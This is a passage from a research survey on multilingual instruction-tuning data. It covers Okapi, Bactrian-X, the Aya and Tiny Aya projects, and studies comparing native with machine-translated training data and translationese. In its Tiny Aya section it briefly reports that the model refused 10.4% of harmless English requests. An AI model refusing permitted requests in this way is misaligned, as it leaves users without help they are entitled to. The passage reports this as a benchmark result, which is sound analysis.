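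Generated answers also tend to be longer than translated ones. Okapi's translated Alpaca answers average about 65 BLOOM tokens in both French and Tamil. Bactrian-X's answers average 129 across the languages in BLOOM's pretraining, presumably because GPT-3.5 produces longer answers than the older model behind Alpaca. For English, however, Bactrian-X keeps the original answers. This complicates the experiments by Ji and Chen and by Soykan and Şahin, who used Bactrian-X to study the effect of adding languages, because the English answers come from a different source than the rest, even though the instructions are parallel.

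### Okapi's reinforcement learning

Okapi also includes data for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns from people's rankings of its answers. In Okapi, ChatGPT did the ranking instead. Lai and colleagues trained a separate model for each language, in these steps:

1. They finetuned a base model on the 52,000 translated Alpaca examples.
2. The model wrote four answers to each of 42,000 other instructions. ChatGPT translated the answers into English and ranked them from best to worst for correctness, coherence and naturalness.
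3. They trained a reward model to predict these rankings.
4. The finetuned model answered the remaining 64,000 instructions, and training adjusted it to earn higher scores from the reward model.

In the third step, the reward model reads an instruction x and gives scores to a better answer y₁ and a worse one y₂. Training minimises

loss = − log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where r is the score and σ turns the difference into a probability. If the better answer scores 3 and the worse one 1, the loss is about 0.13. If the scores are the other way round, it is about 2.13.

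The fourth step maximises the average of

r(x, y) − 0.05 × KL(x, y)

where KL measures how far the model has moved from its finetuned version. Without this penalty, the model could drift into strange text that happens to score well.

The ranking method has a weakness for a multilingual project because ChatGPT was instructed to judge the translated answers, and a clumsy Tamil answer can become fluent English in translation. The rankings probably reflect correctness more than the quality of the Tamil.

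Lai and colleagues tested 7-billion-parameter versions of BLOOM and LLaMA on three multiple-choice exams, which ChatGPT had also translated. ARC covers school science, HellaSwag tests common sense, and the third exam is MMLU. "Finetuned" models learned from all 158,000 examples, while the RLHF models went through the four steps above. The scores are averages over 26 languages for BLOOM and 14 for LLaMA:

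| Base model and test | Base | BLOOMZ | Finetuned | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, ARC | 28.2% | 27.4% | 28.4% | 30.0% |
| BLOOM, HellaSwag | 36.8% | 34.7% | 37.7% | 39.5% |
| BLOOM, MMLU | 27.1% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 26.9% |
| LLaMA, ARC | 33.3% | – | 35.2% | 37.3% |
| LLaMA, HellaSwag | 46.4% | – | 47.1% | 49.6% |
| LLaMA, MMLU | 29.8% | – | 30.1% | 30.8% |

RLHF beat finetuning alone in every row, by 0.3 to 2.5 points. But guessing would score about 25%, so many of these models did little better than chance. RLHF raised BLOOM's average on ARC from 31.5% to 34.0% in the eight high-resource languages, but only from 25.1% to 25.6% in the seven low-resource ones.

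Lai and colleagues take Okapi's advantage over BLOOMZ as evidence that their data is better than xP3. The comparison favours Okapi, however, because each Okapi model was trained in the language it was tested in, while BLOOMZ is a single model for 46 languages, which do not include Russian, German or Italian. The exams are also weak evidence of how well the models answer ordinary requests, and the study did not grade free-text answers, either by hand or automatically.

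### How Bactrian-X performed

Li and colleagues trained one model on all 52 languages at once, using LoRA. Their tests included choosing the more plausible cause or effect (XCOPA), choosing the right ending for a story (XStoryCloze), resolving ambiguous sentences (XWinograd), classifying sentiment (SentimentX) and school exams (EXAMS). For the 7-billion-parameter models, the average scores were:

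| Model | XCOPA | XStoryCloze | XWinograd | SentimentX | EXAMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 50.2 | 57.0 | 58.0 | 31.0 | 28.2 |
| LLaMA tuned on Alpaca | 50.3 | 56.8 | 57.7 | 35.0 | 28.8 |
| LLaMA tuned on Bactrian-X | 51.8 | 58.9 | 60.2 | 42.7 | 29.1 |
| BLOOM | 52.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 | 26.9 | 25.1 |
| BLOOMZ | 52.1 | 58.1 | 60.1 | 37.7 | 31.2 |
| BLOOM tuned on Bactrian-X | 54.8 | 58.6 | 60.8 | 33.3 | 26.2 |

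Most of the gains are one to three points, except on sentiment, where models had to work with translated test labels. BLOOMZ did better on sentiment and exams.

The larger XWinograd gain for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, from 53.0 to 63.7, is doubtful because the base and finetuned models were probably tested on different numbers of questions. The base model's scores are whole percentages in five of the six languages, which suggests only 100 questions in each, while the finetuned model's scores must come from more.

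The more useful evidence comes from free-text answers. Native speakers of six languages ranked four models' answers to 40 translated questions, without knowing which model had written them. First place earned 100 points, second 66, third 33 and last 0:

| Language | LLaMA tuned on Alpaca | LLaMA tuned on Bactrian-X | BLOOMZ | BLOOM tuned on Bactrian-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 16.7 | 69.2 | 27.5 | 86.7 |
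| Indonesian | 11.7 | 71.3 | 37.1 | 80.0 |
| Chinese | 7.1 | 78.3 | 30.0 | 84.6 |
| Burmese | 59.6 | 92.1 | 20.0 | 28.3 |
| Tamil | 2.1 | 46.7 | 67.5 | 83.8 |
| Tagalog | 51.7 | 81.7 | 7.5 | 59.2 |

Both base models did better in all six languages when finetuned on Bactrian-X than on the alternative data. In the published examples, the Alpaca model answers Spanish, French and Arabic questions in English, and BLOOMZ often writes a single short sentence, which partly explains the result. Translated data helped with both problems.

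These points only rank the four models against each other, so a score of 92.1 in Burmese doesn't mean the answers were good. Neither base model had Burmese in its pretraining data. Pretraining also mattered in Tamil, where BLOOMZ ranked above LLaMA tuned on Bactrian-X. BLOOM's pretraining data included Tamil, while LLaMA's did not.

These results don't show whether translating answers works better than generating them. Li and colleagues left that comparison to future work, and the two projects differ in training methods, tests and amounts of data per language.

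### Use since 2023

xP3 later grew into xP3x, which covers 277 languages, while BLOOMZ served as a baseline for both Okapi and Bactrian-X. Okapi's code has hardly changed since its release. Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, an index of software projects, dates the last update to August 2023. Researchers still use the data, however. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) uses Okapi's rankings to study how a model can learn preferences in a new language from as few as 100 examples. The preferences in question are those of a 2023 version of ChatGPT. Bactrian-X remains common in experiments on language mixtures, and *EuroAlpaca* (2026) compares both datasets with a localised one.

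Some later projects had people correct machine translations. For the *Culturally Relevant Instruction Dataset For Arabic*, ChatGPT translated about 9,100 examples from a filtered version of Alpaca. About 12 reviewers then checked these and some 900 questions on Arabic grammar, and could change both instructions and answers to fix mistakes or suit Arabic culture.

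## Data written by volunteers in their own languages: Aya

Even after someone corrects a translated example, its subject is still the one the English writer chose. The Aya project, which the research lab Cohere For AI coordinated for a year, asked people to write their own questions and answers in their own languages. By February 2024 they had produced 204,114 examples in 65 languages, the largest hand-written multilingual instruction dataset at the time. This was far too little to train a model in 101 languages, so the project trained its model mostly on translated and templated data. The model's 2026 successor, Tiny Aya, depends even more on text generated by other models.

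### How volunteers made the examples

Volunteers used a website to write new prompts and answers, edit existing pairs, or rate pairs as good or bad. Singh and colleagues took pairs for editing from older datasets, including machine translations, and volunteers could also edit each other's work. The dataset includes an edited pair only if at least five characters changed, and a language only if it had at least 50 contributions.

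Volunteers wrote 138,844 of the examples (68%) from scratch. Another 43,641 are edited versions of pairs that volunteers had written, and the remaining 21,629 are edits of older datasets and translations. The dataset includes both the originals and their edited versions, so it has fewer distinct questions than examples.

The project had 2,997 registered users in 119 countries, with the most in India (346). Fewer people wrote examples. The 65 languages averaged about 25 contributors each, which implies at most about 1,600 people in total. More than two thirds of registered users were between 18 and 35, and 68% were men. Contributors were active for five days on average.

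Contributions ranged from 14,597 examples in Malagasy, the main language of Madagascar, to 79 in Kurdish. This imbalance didn't follow the usual pattern, because how much a language received depended largely on whether a few people stayed motivated. In 12 languages, five or fewer people wrote everything, and in Zulu and Sindhi a single person did. A group of 35 Burmese volunteers started strongly but withdrew when civil war broke out in Myanmar.

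With so few writers, one person's interests can dominate the examples in a language. Singh and colleagues warn that the French examples might cover the history and food of France but little about Senegal or Québec. But volunteers could also add material that translation from English would not supply. The Telugu group included as many Sathakams, a traditional form of poetry taught in schools, as it could find.

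### Cost, errors and short answers

Aya avoided the high cost of paid writers by using volunteers, who took part out of a sense of community, identity and social justice, according to Singh and colleagues. The project still needed a custom website, local organisers and a year of coordination, and it could not set quotas for unpaid contributors. By comparison, translating and generating most of Bactrian-X's 3.4 million examples cost about $13,000.

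Errors were another problem, since the project did not require any knowledge of AI. One person made 3,684 contributions in English, Somali and Arabic, at least some of which had no instruction, only a piece of text as the "prompt" and its continuation as the "answer". Singh and colleagues relied on peer review to catch such mistakes. Halfway through the project, they also introduced the Aya Score, which showed each contributor's average rating from other volunteers on a public leaderboard. But peer review can't work well in a language with only one active contributor, so the Zulu and Sindhi examples probably had little or no independent checking.

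People also tend to write short answers, which can teach a model to be terse. The guidelines asked volunteers to expand short answers into full sentences or paragraphs, and edits made answers 25% longer on average. Answers also became longer after the Aya Score was introduced. In the portion that Üstün and colleagues used for training, answers average 501 characters, more than twice the average in their translated datasets (219). Answers written by Command, Cohere's commercial model, and then translated are more than twice as long again (1,080). Raters approved of longer pairs somewhat more often (a correlation of 0.27), although Singh and colleagues caution that length doesn't guarantee quality.

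Volunteers approved of about 81% of the pairs that other volunteers had written from scratch, compared with about 50% of those from xP3. The reviewers had learned the project's guidelines, though, so they may have favoured pairs that followed them.

### The Aya Collection and the Aya Evaluation Suite

The project released two other resources with similar names. The Aya Collection has 513 million examples in 114 languages, and the hand-written Aya Dataset makes up about 0.04% of it. The rest comes from templates and machine translation. Fluent speakers wrote templates in the languages they knew for 44 existing datasets, whereas xP3 had used English templates or machine translations of them. Singh and colleagues translated 19 datasets into 101 languages with a 3.3-billion-parameter NLLB model. They discarded the output for Arabic in Latin script and Minangkabau in Arabic script because it contained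 too many errors.

The Aya Evaluation Suite tests how well models answer open-ended requests. It has three parts:

- 250 prompts in each of seven languages, written by speakers and held back from the Aya Dataset;
- 200 English prompts from Dolly, machine-translated into 101 languages;
- corrected versions of those translations in six languages.

One Dolly prompt, a question about whether "bleak" or "weary" is a species of fish, shows why the corrections were necessary. In the Spanish machine translation, the options became "discouraged" and "tired", so the question had no right answer. A professional editor put in the Spanish name of the fish, but that makes the question too easy, because the English version depends on "bleak" also being an ordinary adjective.

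Other researchers have since used the Aya Dataset as the native data in a controlled comparison with translated data and as seeds for generating new examples.

### How much human data the Aya model needed

Üstün and colleagues used these resources to finetune the 13-billion-parameter mT5. Although the model was already old, they chose it because its pretraining covered 101 languages. They had about 203 million examples to draw on, including xP3x and the translated Command answers. At least two people reviewed every xP3x template, and the project removed half of the English templates and 36% of the multilingual ones for faults such as very short answers or bad grammar.

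To find the best mixture, they trained three versions of the model that gave different weights to each type of data. The base model, the data sources and the length of training (30,000 updates, or about 25 million examples) stayed the same. The Aya Dataset has only about 200,000 usable examples, so each version repeated them many times:

| | Human-heavy | Template-heavy | Translation-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
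| Written by Aya volunteers | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Templates and other existing datasets | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Translated | 45% | 30% | 70% |
| Approximate repeats of each Aya Dataset example | 31 | 25 | 13 |
| Accuracy on four unseen tests | 73.9% | 75.1% | 73.9% |
| Translation into English (BLEU) | 25.1 | 25.0 | 29.1 |
| Translation from English (BLEU) | 18.9 | 18.6 | 19.0 |
| Summarisation (ROUGE) | 22.2 | 23.2 | 22.0 |
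| Answering questions about a passage (F1) | 77.9 | 78.8 | 77.8 |

The three versions scored within about one point of each other, except in translation into English. Üstün and colleagues report that the human-heavy version generally did worst, and suspect that it overfitted, or learned the repeated examples too closely. But it matched the translation-heavy version on the unseen tests and scored slightly higher in summarisation and question answering. The template-heavy version repeated the human examples nearly as often and scored best on three of the five measures, so repetition does not convincingly explain the small differences.

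The experiment also provides little evidence about the value of human writing itself. Even the human-heavy version was trained mostly on other data, and its human share was only five percentage points higher than the template-heavy version's. English made up 19.9% of the template-heavy mixture but 8.1% of the translation-heavy one, which could also have affected the results. None of the tests in the table measures whether an answer to an everyday request reads naturally.

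For open-ended requests, Üstün and colleagues compared only the template-heavy and translation-heavy versions. GPT-4 preferred the translation-heavy version's answers 47% of the time and the template-heavy version's 31%, and the rest were ties. The researchers attribute this to their choice of datasets to translate, which favoured longer and more varied answers. They made the translation-heavy version the final Aya model.

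Another experiment gives better evidence that the small human-written set helps. Üstün and colleagues started with xP3x alone, then added the speakers' templates, the translated data, and finally the Aya Dataset. Most of the gain on multiple-choice tests came in the step that added the speakers' templates and removed bad xP3x ones. Most of the gain in translation came with the translated data. Every addition, including the Aya Dataset, improved open-ended answers. So a small native set seems to be useful on top of a large translated one, at least for conversation, but it can't match the larger set's volume or language coverage.

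Annotators preferred the final Aya model's answers 77% of the time on average when comparing them with those of mT0, which has the same base model but was finetuned on xP3. Length probably contributed, since Aya's answers averaged 310 characters and mT0's averaged 49. The same annotators complained that Aya repeated itself, chose odd words, got facts wrong and made grammatical mistakes, especially in Russian and Serbian. Üstün and colleagues suspect that errors in the translated training data caused many of these problems.

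The project also used a model to write its safety data. Before safety training, Aya gave harmful answers to 89% to 90% of a set of harmful requests in English, Arabic and Hindi. Because writing refusals by hand in every language would have been expensive, Üstün and colleagues gave an early Aya model a translated instruction to reject harmful requests, collected its refusals and added them to the training mixture with a weight of 3%. Harmful answers then fell to between 4% and 11%.

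### Tiny Aya and the move to machine-written data

Two years later, *Tiny Aya* (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller model that covers 70 languages with 3.35 billion parameters. A compressed version runs on a phone. The paper's account of the finetuning data mentions no new writing by volunteers. Speakers helped in other ways, such as by reviewing the lists of very common words that the project used to filter pretraining text.

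The data starts from existing datasets, both public and internal, and fills in missing languages in up to three steps:

1. One of two models translates the prompt. Salamanca and colleagues chose between Cohere's Command A Translate and DeepSeek-V3 for each language, based on automatic estimates of translation quality. If the original answer is good enough, the model translates that too, and the example is finished.
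2. For some conversational prompts, a model then removes signs of translation, adds local references or makes the task harder.
3. Three models (Gemma 3 27B, Command A and DeepSeek-V3) each answer the prompt in the target language, and Command A combines the best parts into a single answer.

Salamanca and colleagues translate because natural text is much scarcer in rarer languages. They rewrite prompts because translations sound unnatural and keep an English-speaking point of view. They combine answers from different models because the models' fluency and accuracy vary by language. A language model now adds the local references that volunteers supplied in the first Aya project.

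The main finetuned version, Tiny Aya Global, was trained on data from all regions. Salamanca and colleagues also trained three models on narrower mixtures, then merged each one's weights with those of a model trained on all regions, which restored some general ability and safety. The resulting models are Earth, intended for Africa and West Asia, Fire, for South Asia, and Water, for Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. English is the largest language in every mixture. The regional models improved on Tiny Aya Global most in translation from English, with average gains ranging from 1.7 points in African languages to 5.5 in South Asian ones, on a 100-point scale of overlap with a reference translation. Fire and Water did much worse in African languages, which their regional data left out.

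The table compares Tiny Aya Global with three other small models, all without extended reasoning. For open-ended requests, GPT-4.1 rated the answers for accuracy, instruction following, coherence and fluency:

| Test | Tiny Aya Global | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended requests, 66 languages | 86.9 | 77.6 | 67.3 | 81.1 |
| Standard deviation across those languages | 6.2 | 24.9 | 30.2 | 18.3 |
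| Translation from English, 66 languages | 43.5 | 38.9 | 30.5 | 36.1 |
| Arithmetic, 35 languages | 52.8% | 55.4% | 60.9% | 62.5% |
| Arithmetic, African languages only | 39.2% | 17.6% | 6.3% | 20.9% |
| Multiple-choice exam (Global MMLU), 42 languages | 44.9% | 45.3% | 49.3% | 54.8% |

Tiny Aya's advantage is in languages with little text on the web. The other models' scores for open-ended answers dropped steeply in those languages, while Tiny Aya's stayed much more even. In arithmetic, Tiny Aya was behind all three models on average but nearly twice as accurate as the best of them in African languages. The arithmetic result is more reliable because native speakers checked that test's translations. The open-ended test may have favored Tiny Aya, because Command A Translate and DeepSeek-V3 translated both the test prompts and much of Tiny Aya's training data.

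Tiny Aya also gave safe answers more consistently across ten languages. Its lowest rate in any of them was 87.0%, compared with 79.9% for Gemma 3 4B and 53.7% for Qwen3.5 4B. Salamanca and colleagues found that their models were safest in languages included in the finetuning data. However, Command A judged the answers, and it had also combined the training answers under instructions to keep them safe, so it may have favoured Tiny Aya. On a separate English test, Tiny Aya refused 10.4% of harmless requests, compared with 3.6% for Gemma.

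It is less clear how well machine-written local references replace speakers' knowledge. Salamanca and colleagues tested the models on stories about etiquette, translated into the main language of each of 75 countries. At least one version of Tiny Aya beat Gemma 3 4B in 39 of them, just over half, even though several versions of Tiny Aya were compared with only one of Gemma. On questions about everyday life in 16 countries and regions, such as common school cafeteria food in Algeria, Tiny Aya's versions were ahead in eight. The models generally did better when the questions were in English than in the local language, and the gap was widest in Africa and South Asia.

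## Native against translated data: a comparison in Spanish, Russian and Chinese

*Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a model loses by learning from translated examples instead of native ones, using equal amounts of each. Models trained on native examples did better on several tests, but their advantage nearly vanished on translated exams in mathematics and general knowledge. Researchers often use translated exams to evaluate models outside English, so they could easily overlook the faults of translated training data.

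### Equal amounts of native and translated data

The native examples came from the Aya Dataset, with 3,854 in Spanish, 423 in Russian and 3,944 in Chinese. For each language, Chen and colleagues sampled the same number of Aya's English examples and translated them twice, once with Google Translate and once with Command R, a Cohere language model. They then used LoRA to finetune eight base models on one training set at a time. The models were Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2B and 7B, and five sizes of Qwen1.5 from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

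The Aya Dataset also contains some edited translations, so "native" is only approximately right. None of the three languages is low-resource. Chen and colleagues chose languages for which they could expect decent translations and base models that already wrote reasonably well. In a low-resource language such as Hausa, worse translations might widen the gap between native and translated data, or a weaker base model might narrow it.

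They used nine tests. For the six with fixed answers and published scores, the table gives averages over the eight models. The gap is defined as

gap = native score − (Command R score + Google score) / 2

| Test | Origin | Native data | Command R data | Google data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TyDi QA, questions about articles | Written in Russian | 28.3 | 27.3 | 24.9 | 2.2 |
| CMMLU, multiple-choice exam | Written in Chinese | 53.6 | 50.9 | 50.9 | 2.7 |
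| XQuAD, finding an answer in a passage | Translated by people | 25.1 | 18.1 | 16.9 | 7.6 |
| MGSM, arithmetic | Translated by people | 23.1 | 22.0 | 23.4 | 0.4 |
| MMLU, multiple-choice exam | Translated by ChatGPT | 42.2 | 41.5 | 41.6 | 0.7 |
| MMLU, Spanish and Chinese only | Translated by people | 43.1 | 41.9 | 42.1 | 1.1 |

On C-Eval, another exam written in Chinese, native data also gave better results than translated data in most cases. The advantage is less consistent for individual models. On TyDi QA, for instance, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B did slightly better with Command R's translations than with native data.

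XQuAD has the largest gap in the table, even though its passages and questions come from English. Strict scoring is unlikely to explain the gap. XQuAD requires an exact match, so a model that puts the right phrase in a full sentence scores zero, but the gap grows to about 10 points when the scoring accepts any answer containing the right phrase. Local knowledge is also an unlikely explanation, because the passage contains the answer.

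### Open-ended answers and their judges

The remaining two tests each had 50 open-ended questions per language from OpenAssistant. In one, people had translated the questions from English, and in the other, speakers had originally written them in Spanish, Russian or Chinese. GPT-4-Turbo and Command R+ each rated every answer from 1 to 5, so a model's total could range from 50 to 250. These are again averages over the eight models:

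| Questions | Judge | Native data | Translated data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | GPT-4-Turbo | 166.2 | 121.1 | 45.1 |
| Translated | Command R+ | 155.2 | 155.0 | 0.2 |
| Native | GPT-4-Turbo | 160.2 | 160.6 | −0.4 |
| Native | Command R+ | 158.9 | 160.2 | −1.3 |

Chen and colleagues cite the first row as part of their evidence that free-text tasks reveal the difference between native and translated data. However, the gap appears in only one of the four combinations. If native examples generally taught models to write better answers, the gap should also appear in GPT-4-Turbo's scores on native questions. On the translated questions, GPT-4-Turbo gave Gemma 7B 216.5 points with native data and about 154 with translated data, but on the native questions it gave 206 and 201.

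Chen and colleagues suggest that the judges' training may have included translated data. That could explain why the two judges disagree, but not why GPT-4-Turbo's judgments vary so much between question sets. No humans graded the answers, so the 45-point gap is weak evidence until someone reproduces it.

### Larger gaps in stronger models

Chen and colleagues expected the source of the data to matter more for stronger models, because a weak model gets most questions wrong whichever data it was trained on. For each test on which native data had done better, they calculated how the gap between the native and translated scores correlated with the native score. The correlation was weak for TyDi QA, CMMLU and C-Eval, but strong for XQuAD and the open-ended questions. On XQuAD, the gap was 1 point for Gemma 2B and about 11 points for Qwen1.5 7B.

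Part of this correlation arises because the gap is calculated from the native score. If a model tuned on native data scores well by luck, both its score and its gap go up. Across the eight models' average XQuAD scores, the gap has a correlation of 0.78 with the native score but only 0.51 with the translated one. Luck in the translated scores pushes the second figure down, so the true correlation probably lies between the two. Better models plausibly benefit more from native data, but eight models are too few to estimate how much more.

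### Missing knowledge or faulty wording

Translated data is limited to subjects that English speakers chose to write about, and its wording may be unnatural or wrong. Translation can also make a task impossible. To find out whether the subjects or the wording does more harm, Chen and colleagues used round-trip translation, translating the native Russian and Chinese examples into English and back again. A Chinese question about the Mid-Autumn Festival, for example, would still be about the festival, but its wording would have passed through a translation system twice.

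They compared models trained on this data with models trained on text translated once from English. The table gives averages for the five larger models in their main comparison:

| Training data | CMMLU (Chinese) | TyDi QA (Russian) |
|---|---|---|
| Native | 59.4 | 31.0 |
| Round trip, Command R | 58.1 | 28.8 |
| Round trip, Google | 58.6 | 29.4 |
| Once from English, Command R | 56.5 | 30.1 |
| Once from English, Google | 56.2 | 27.1 |

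On CMMLU, round-trip data produced higher scores than data translated from English for all five models with both translation systems. Translating native text into another language and back lowered scores by 0.8 to 1.4 points, and replacing it with text translated from English lowered them by another 1.6 to 2.5. Chen and colleagues conclude that missing local knowledge could do more harm than translation errors. The Russian results are mixed. Round-trip data scored higher in six of ten comparisons, but lower on average when Command R did the translating.

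The conclusion requires that the two sets differ only in local knowledge and in the number of translations, but they contain entirely different questions by different people. They may therefore also differ in difficulty, answer length, task type and quality. The English part of Aya may be unusually weak, because one of its most prolific contributors submitted some pairs without an instruction. If Chen and colleagues' sample included many of these, the models trained on it would do worse for reasons unrelated to China or Russia.

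A second translation also doesn't necessarily make the wording worse. A Chinese idiom translated into stiff English may return to its original form when translated back, whereas an English idiom may have no natural Chinese equivalent. The round-trip text could therefore read more naturally than text translated once from English. A better test would have Chinese speakers rewrite the examples of English origin in natural Chinese, changing the wording but not the content.

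### What closed the gap

Chen and colleagues tried two ways of limiting the damage from translated data. One was to reduce the learning rate from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶, inspired by Chirkova and Nikoulina's finding that this setting strongly affects transfer between languages. The other was to train on eight languages at once, with 241 examples in each. The table shows averages for Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and the two largest Qwen1.5 models, with the native score first and the translated score second:

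| Test | Original settings | Lower learning rate | Eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| TyDi QA | 33.3 / 30.7 | 29.6 / 29.7 | 31.6 / 29.2 |
| CMMLU | 58.0 / 55.5 | 57.9 / 57.9 | 58.4 / 57.9 |
| XQuAD | 29.8 / 21.6 | 25.1 / 24.7 | 34.0 / 24.9 |
| Translated open-ended questions, GPT-4-Turbo | 194.9 / 140.2 | – | 171.5 / 138.6 |

They conclude that such measures can close the gap on structured tasks, such as multiple-choice exams, but not on tasks where the model writes its own answer. The results for multilingual training support this, since it nearly closed the gap on CMMLU and left a large one on XQuAD. But the lower learning rate removed almost the whole gap on XQuAD as well.

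The lower learning rate narrowed the gap largely by making finetuning too weak to have much effect. All three training sets then gave nearly the same scores, and models lost much of what they had gained from native data. Llama 2 7B fell from 30.3 to 18.5 on XQuAD, and Qwen1.5 7B fell from 37.0 to 22.4 on TyDi QA. Llama and Gemma improved on TyDi QA at the lower rate, so the best setting depends on the model. On arithmetic and translated MMLU, the gaps were already small and neither change made a clear difference.

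The CMMLU scores are also evidence against the explanation based on missing knowledge. With the lower learning rate, models trained on translated data matched the score that native data had produced at the original settings, so they can't have needed facts from the native examples to reach it. More likely, the models had learned the relevant facts in pretraining, and finetuning on translated examples at the higher learning rate interfered with their use. This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis. Native examples may interfere less with the use of those facts.

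### How finetuning produces translationese

Most of these tests barely measure how well a model writes. A model answers CMMLU with a letter, so stiff Chinese doesn't lower its score. Studies that examine wording directly give stronger reasons to worry about it.

The Swedish linguist Martin Gellerstam introduced the term "translationese" in 1986 in a study of Swedish novels translated from English. Translated texts tend to be simpler and more explicit, and to stay close to the sentence structure of the original. One of Gellerstam's examples is "a silly thing happened". The literal Swedish version, *en fånig sak hände*, is understandable, but a Swede would more naturally write *något fånigt hände*, "something silly happened".

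Modern translation systems still produce unnatural wording. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, 2026) collects 600 subtitle sentences that an older system had translated badly, such as "this dope watch", which became the Swedish for "this drug watch". GPT-5 made fewer mistakes, but the annotator judged its version as good as a human alternative in only about 40% of cases, and better in another 6%. Both systems translated the "gift" in "Simone, your gift" as *gåva*, which is correct but too formal for the situation.

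Language models translate too literally, despite seeing huge amounts of natural text in pretraining. *Lost in Literalism* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the problem to finetuning. Professional translators marked unnatural passages, known as translationese, in translations by several models, including GPT-4. On average, 45% of the English-to-Chinese documents and 51% of the German-to-English ones had translationese in more than a fifth of their text. Asking a model to write naturally did not reliably help. But when GPT-4 polished its own translations in a second step, the affected share fell from 43% to 25%, so it could evidently write more naturally than it did when asked to translate.

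Li and colleagues then had the translators examine 500 sampled examples from a popular dataset for training translation models. By the same standard, 40.4% of the Chinese examples and 34.2% of the English ones had significant translationese. To test whether this mattered, they finetuned Llama 3.1 8B on three versions of the data and had the translators rank the resulting models' translations from 1 (best) to 3:

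| Reference translations used in training | English to Chinese | German to English |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| New translations by GPT-4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Originals polished by GPT-4 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

The source sentences were the same in all three versions, so missing local knowledge can't explain the difference. Dropping the least natural 20% of the examples also improved the naturalness and quality of the translations. These models learned only to translate, so the experiment doesn't directly show the effect on a general assistant.

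Kunz (2026), in *Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly — and Forgotten Quickly*, gave models pairs of Swedish sentences and checked which one in each pair they assigned the higher probability. One pair contrasts *Låt oss ta en titt*, a literal version of "let us take a look", with the more idiomatic *Kom så kollar vi*, "come, then we check". During finetuning on machine-translated instructions, the models' preference for idiomatic Swedish dropped early and sharply. Their ability to tell correct sentences from incorrect ones declined only slightly, so a test of grammar would have missed most of the harm.

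Native speakers notice the difference too. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2026), two models started from the same Norwegian base model and learned from the same prompts. One was trained to imitate machine-translated answers. The other was trained briefly on 1,000 English examples, then by reinforcement learning on its own Norwegian answers, which another model scored for overall quality. Five native speakers compared the fluency of the two models' answers to 100 prompts and preferred the second model's 67.5% of the time. Because the training methods also differ, translated wording may not account for the whole result.

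Translated text seems to have similar effects in pretraining. In *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, Kunz (2026) trained small models on English text translated from 24 languages, and none predicted native English text as well as a model trained on native English. In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) found that models pretrained on native Norwegian text completed idioms and answered a national broadcaster's quiz questions better than models pretrained on translations.

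### Why translated tests miss the difference

For the five larger models, Chen and colleagues' scores on the machine-translated and professionally translated versions of MMLU were never more than 1.2 points apart, so bad translation is not the main reason that the exam showed so little difference. However, both versions contain the same questions, originally written in English, and models answer them with only a letter.

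Multiple-choice tests hide faulty wording. Idahl and colleagues pretrained models on text translated into Swedish by three different systems, and the models did about equally well on standard tests, most of them multiple-choice. But when a language model judged the fluency of text that models wrote in five languages, those trained on better translations won more often. Even this judge may have missed some flaws, because it rated models trained on translations no worse than those trained on native text, whereas people in a small blind comparison preferred the native-data models in five of six languages.

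Translated exams hide gaps in a model's local knowledge because of what they ask about. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) tested 29 models on translated MMLU and on native tests in five Nordic and Baltic languages. After they accounted for each model's size and general command of the language, the translated score explained a further 12.8% of the variation between models on Skolprov, a collection of Swedish university entrance and professional licensing exams, but no significant further variation on questions about Swedish people and events. Those questions also required written rather than multiple-choice answers, so the format may have contributed to the difference.

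Scores on native exams can also match users' preferences more closely than scores on translated ones. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) compares test scores with results from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote on which model's answer is better. In Chinese, scores on CMMLU, a native exam, correlated with these votes at 0.68, while scores on two translated versions of MMLU correlated at 0.47 and 0.49. A developer who has finetuned a model on translated Chinese should therefore test it on CMMLU rather than translated MMLU, and also ask Chinese speakers to read its answers, because neither exam measures how well it writes.

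## When translation breaks the task: EuroAlpaca

Translation can destroy the task in a training example even when the result reads well, for instance by removing the error from an error-correction exercise. A model can still learn the task from a translation that is only stiffly worded. In *EuroAlpaca*, published in September 2026, Aleix Sant, Jordi Luque and Carlos Escolano sort the Alpaca examples by whether they survive translation, rebuild the ones that don't, and measure the effect. Models finetuned on plain machine translations became worse at following precise instructions, while models finetuned on the repaired data became slightly better.

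### Fluent translations that ruin an example

An Alpaca example has an instruction, an answer and sometimes an input, such as a sentence for the model to correct. Translating each of these fields separately can break the relation between them:

| English example | Direct translation | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the grammar: "You was late to the party" | French: the input and the answer are both *Tu étais en retard à la fête* | The input has a French mistake: *Tu était en retard à la fête* |
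| Words that rhyme with "cat": bat, rat, hat, mat | German: words that rhyme with *Katze*: *Fledermaus, Ratte, Hut, Matte* | Words that rhyme with *Haus*: *Maus, Klaus, Applaus, hinaus* |
| A five-letter word starting with "d" and ending with "s": dress | Spanish: *vestido* | *dosis* |
| The meaning of "It's raining cats and dogs" | Danish: *Det regner katte og hunde*, which is not a Danish idiom | *Det står ned i stænger*, a Danish idiom for heavy rain |
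| Classify a statement as true or false: True | Spanish: *Es cierto* ("it is true"), which is not one of the labels | The instruction and the label stay in English |

The French translation is grammatical, but it teaches a model to return a sentence unchanged when a user asks for a correction. Translation also breaks word-count instructions, since an English answer of exactly ten words may have seven in Finnish. In a database example, translation into Albanian turns the SQL command "SELECT" into *ZGJIDH*, so the query no longer runs.

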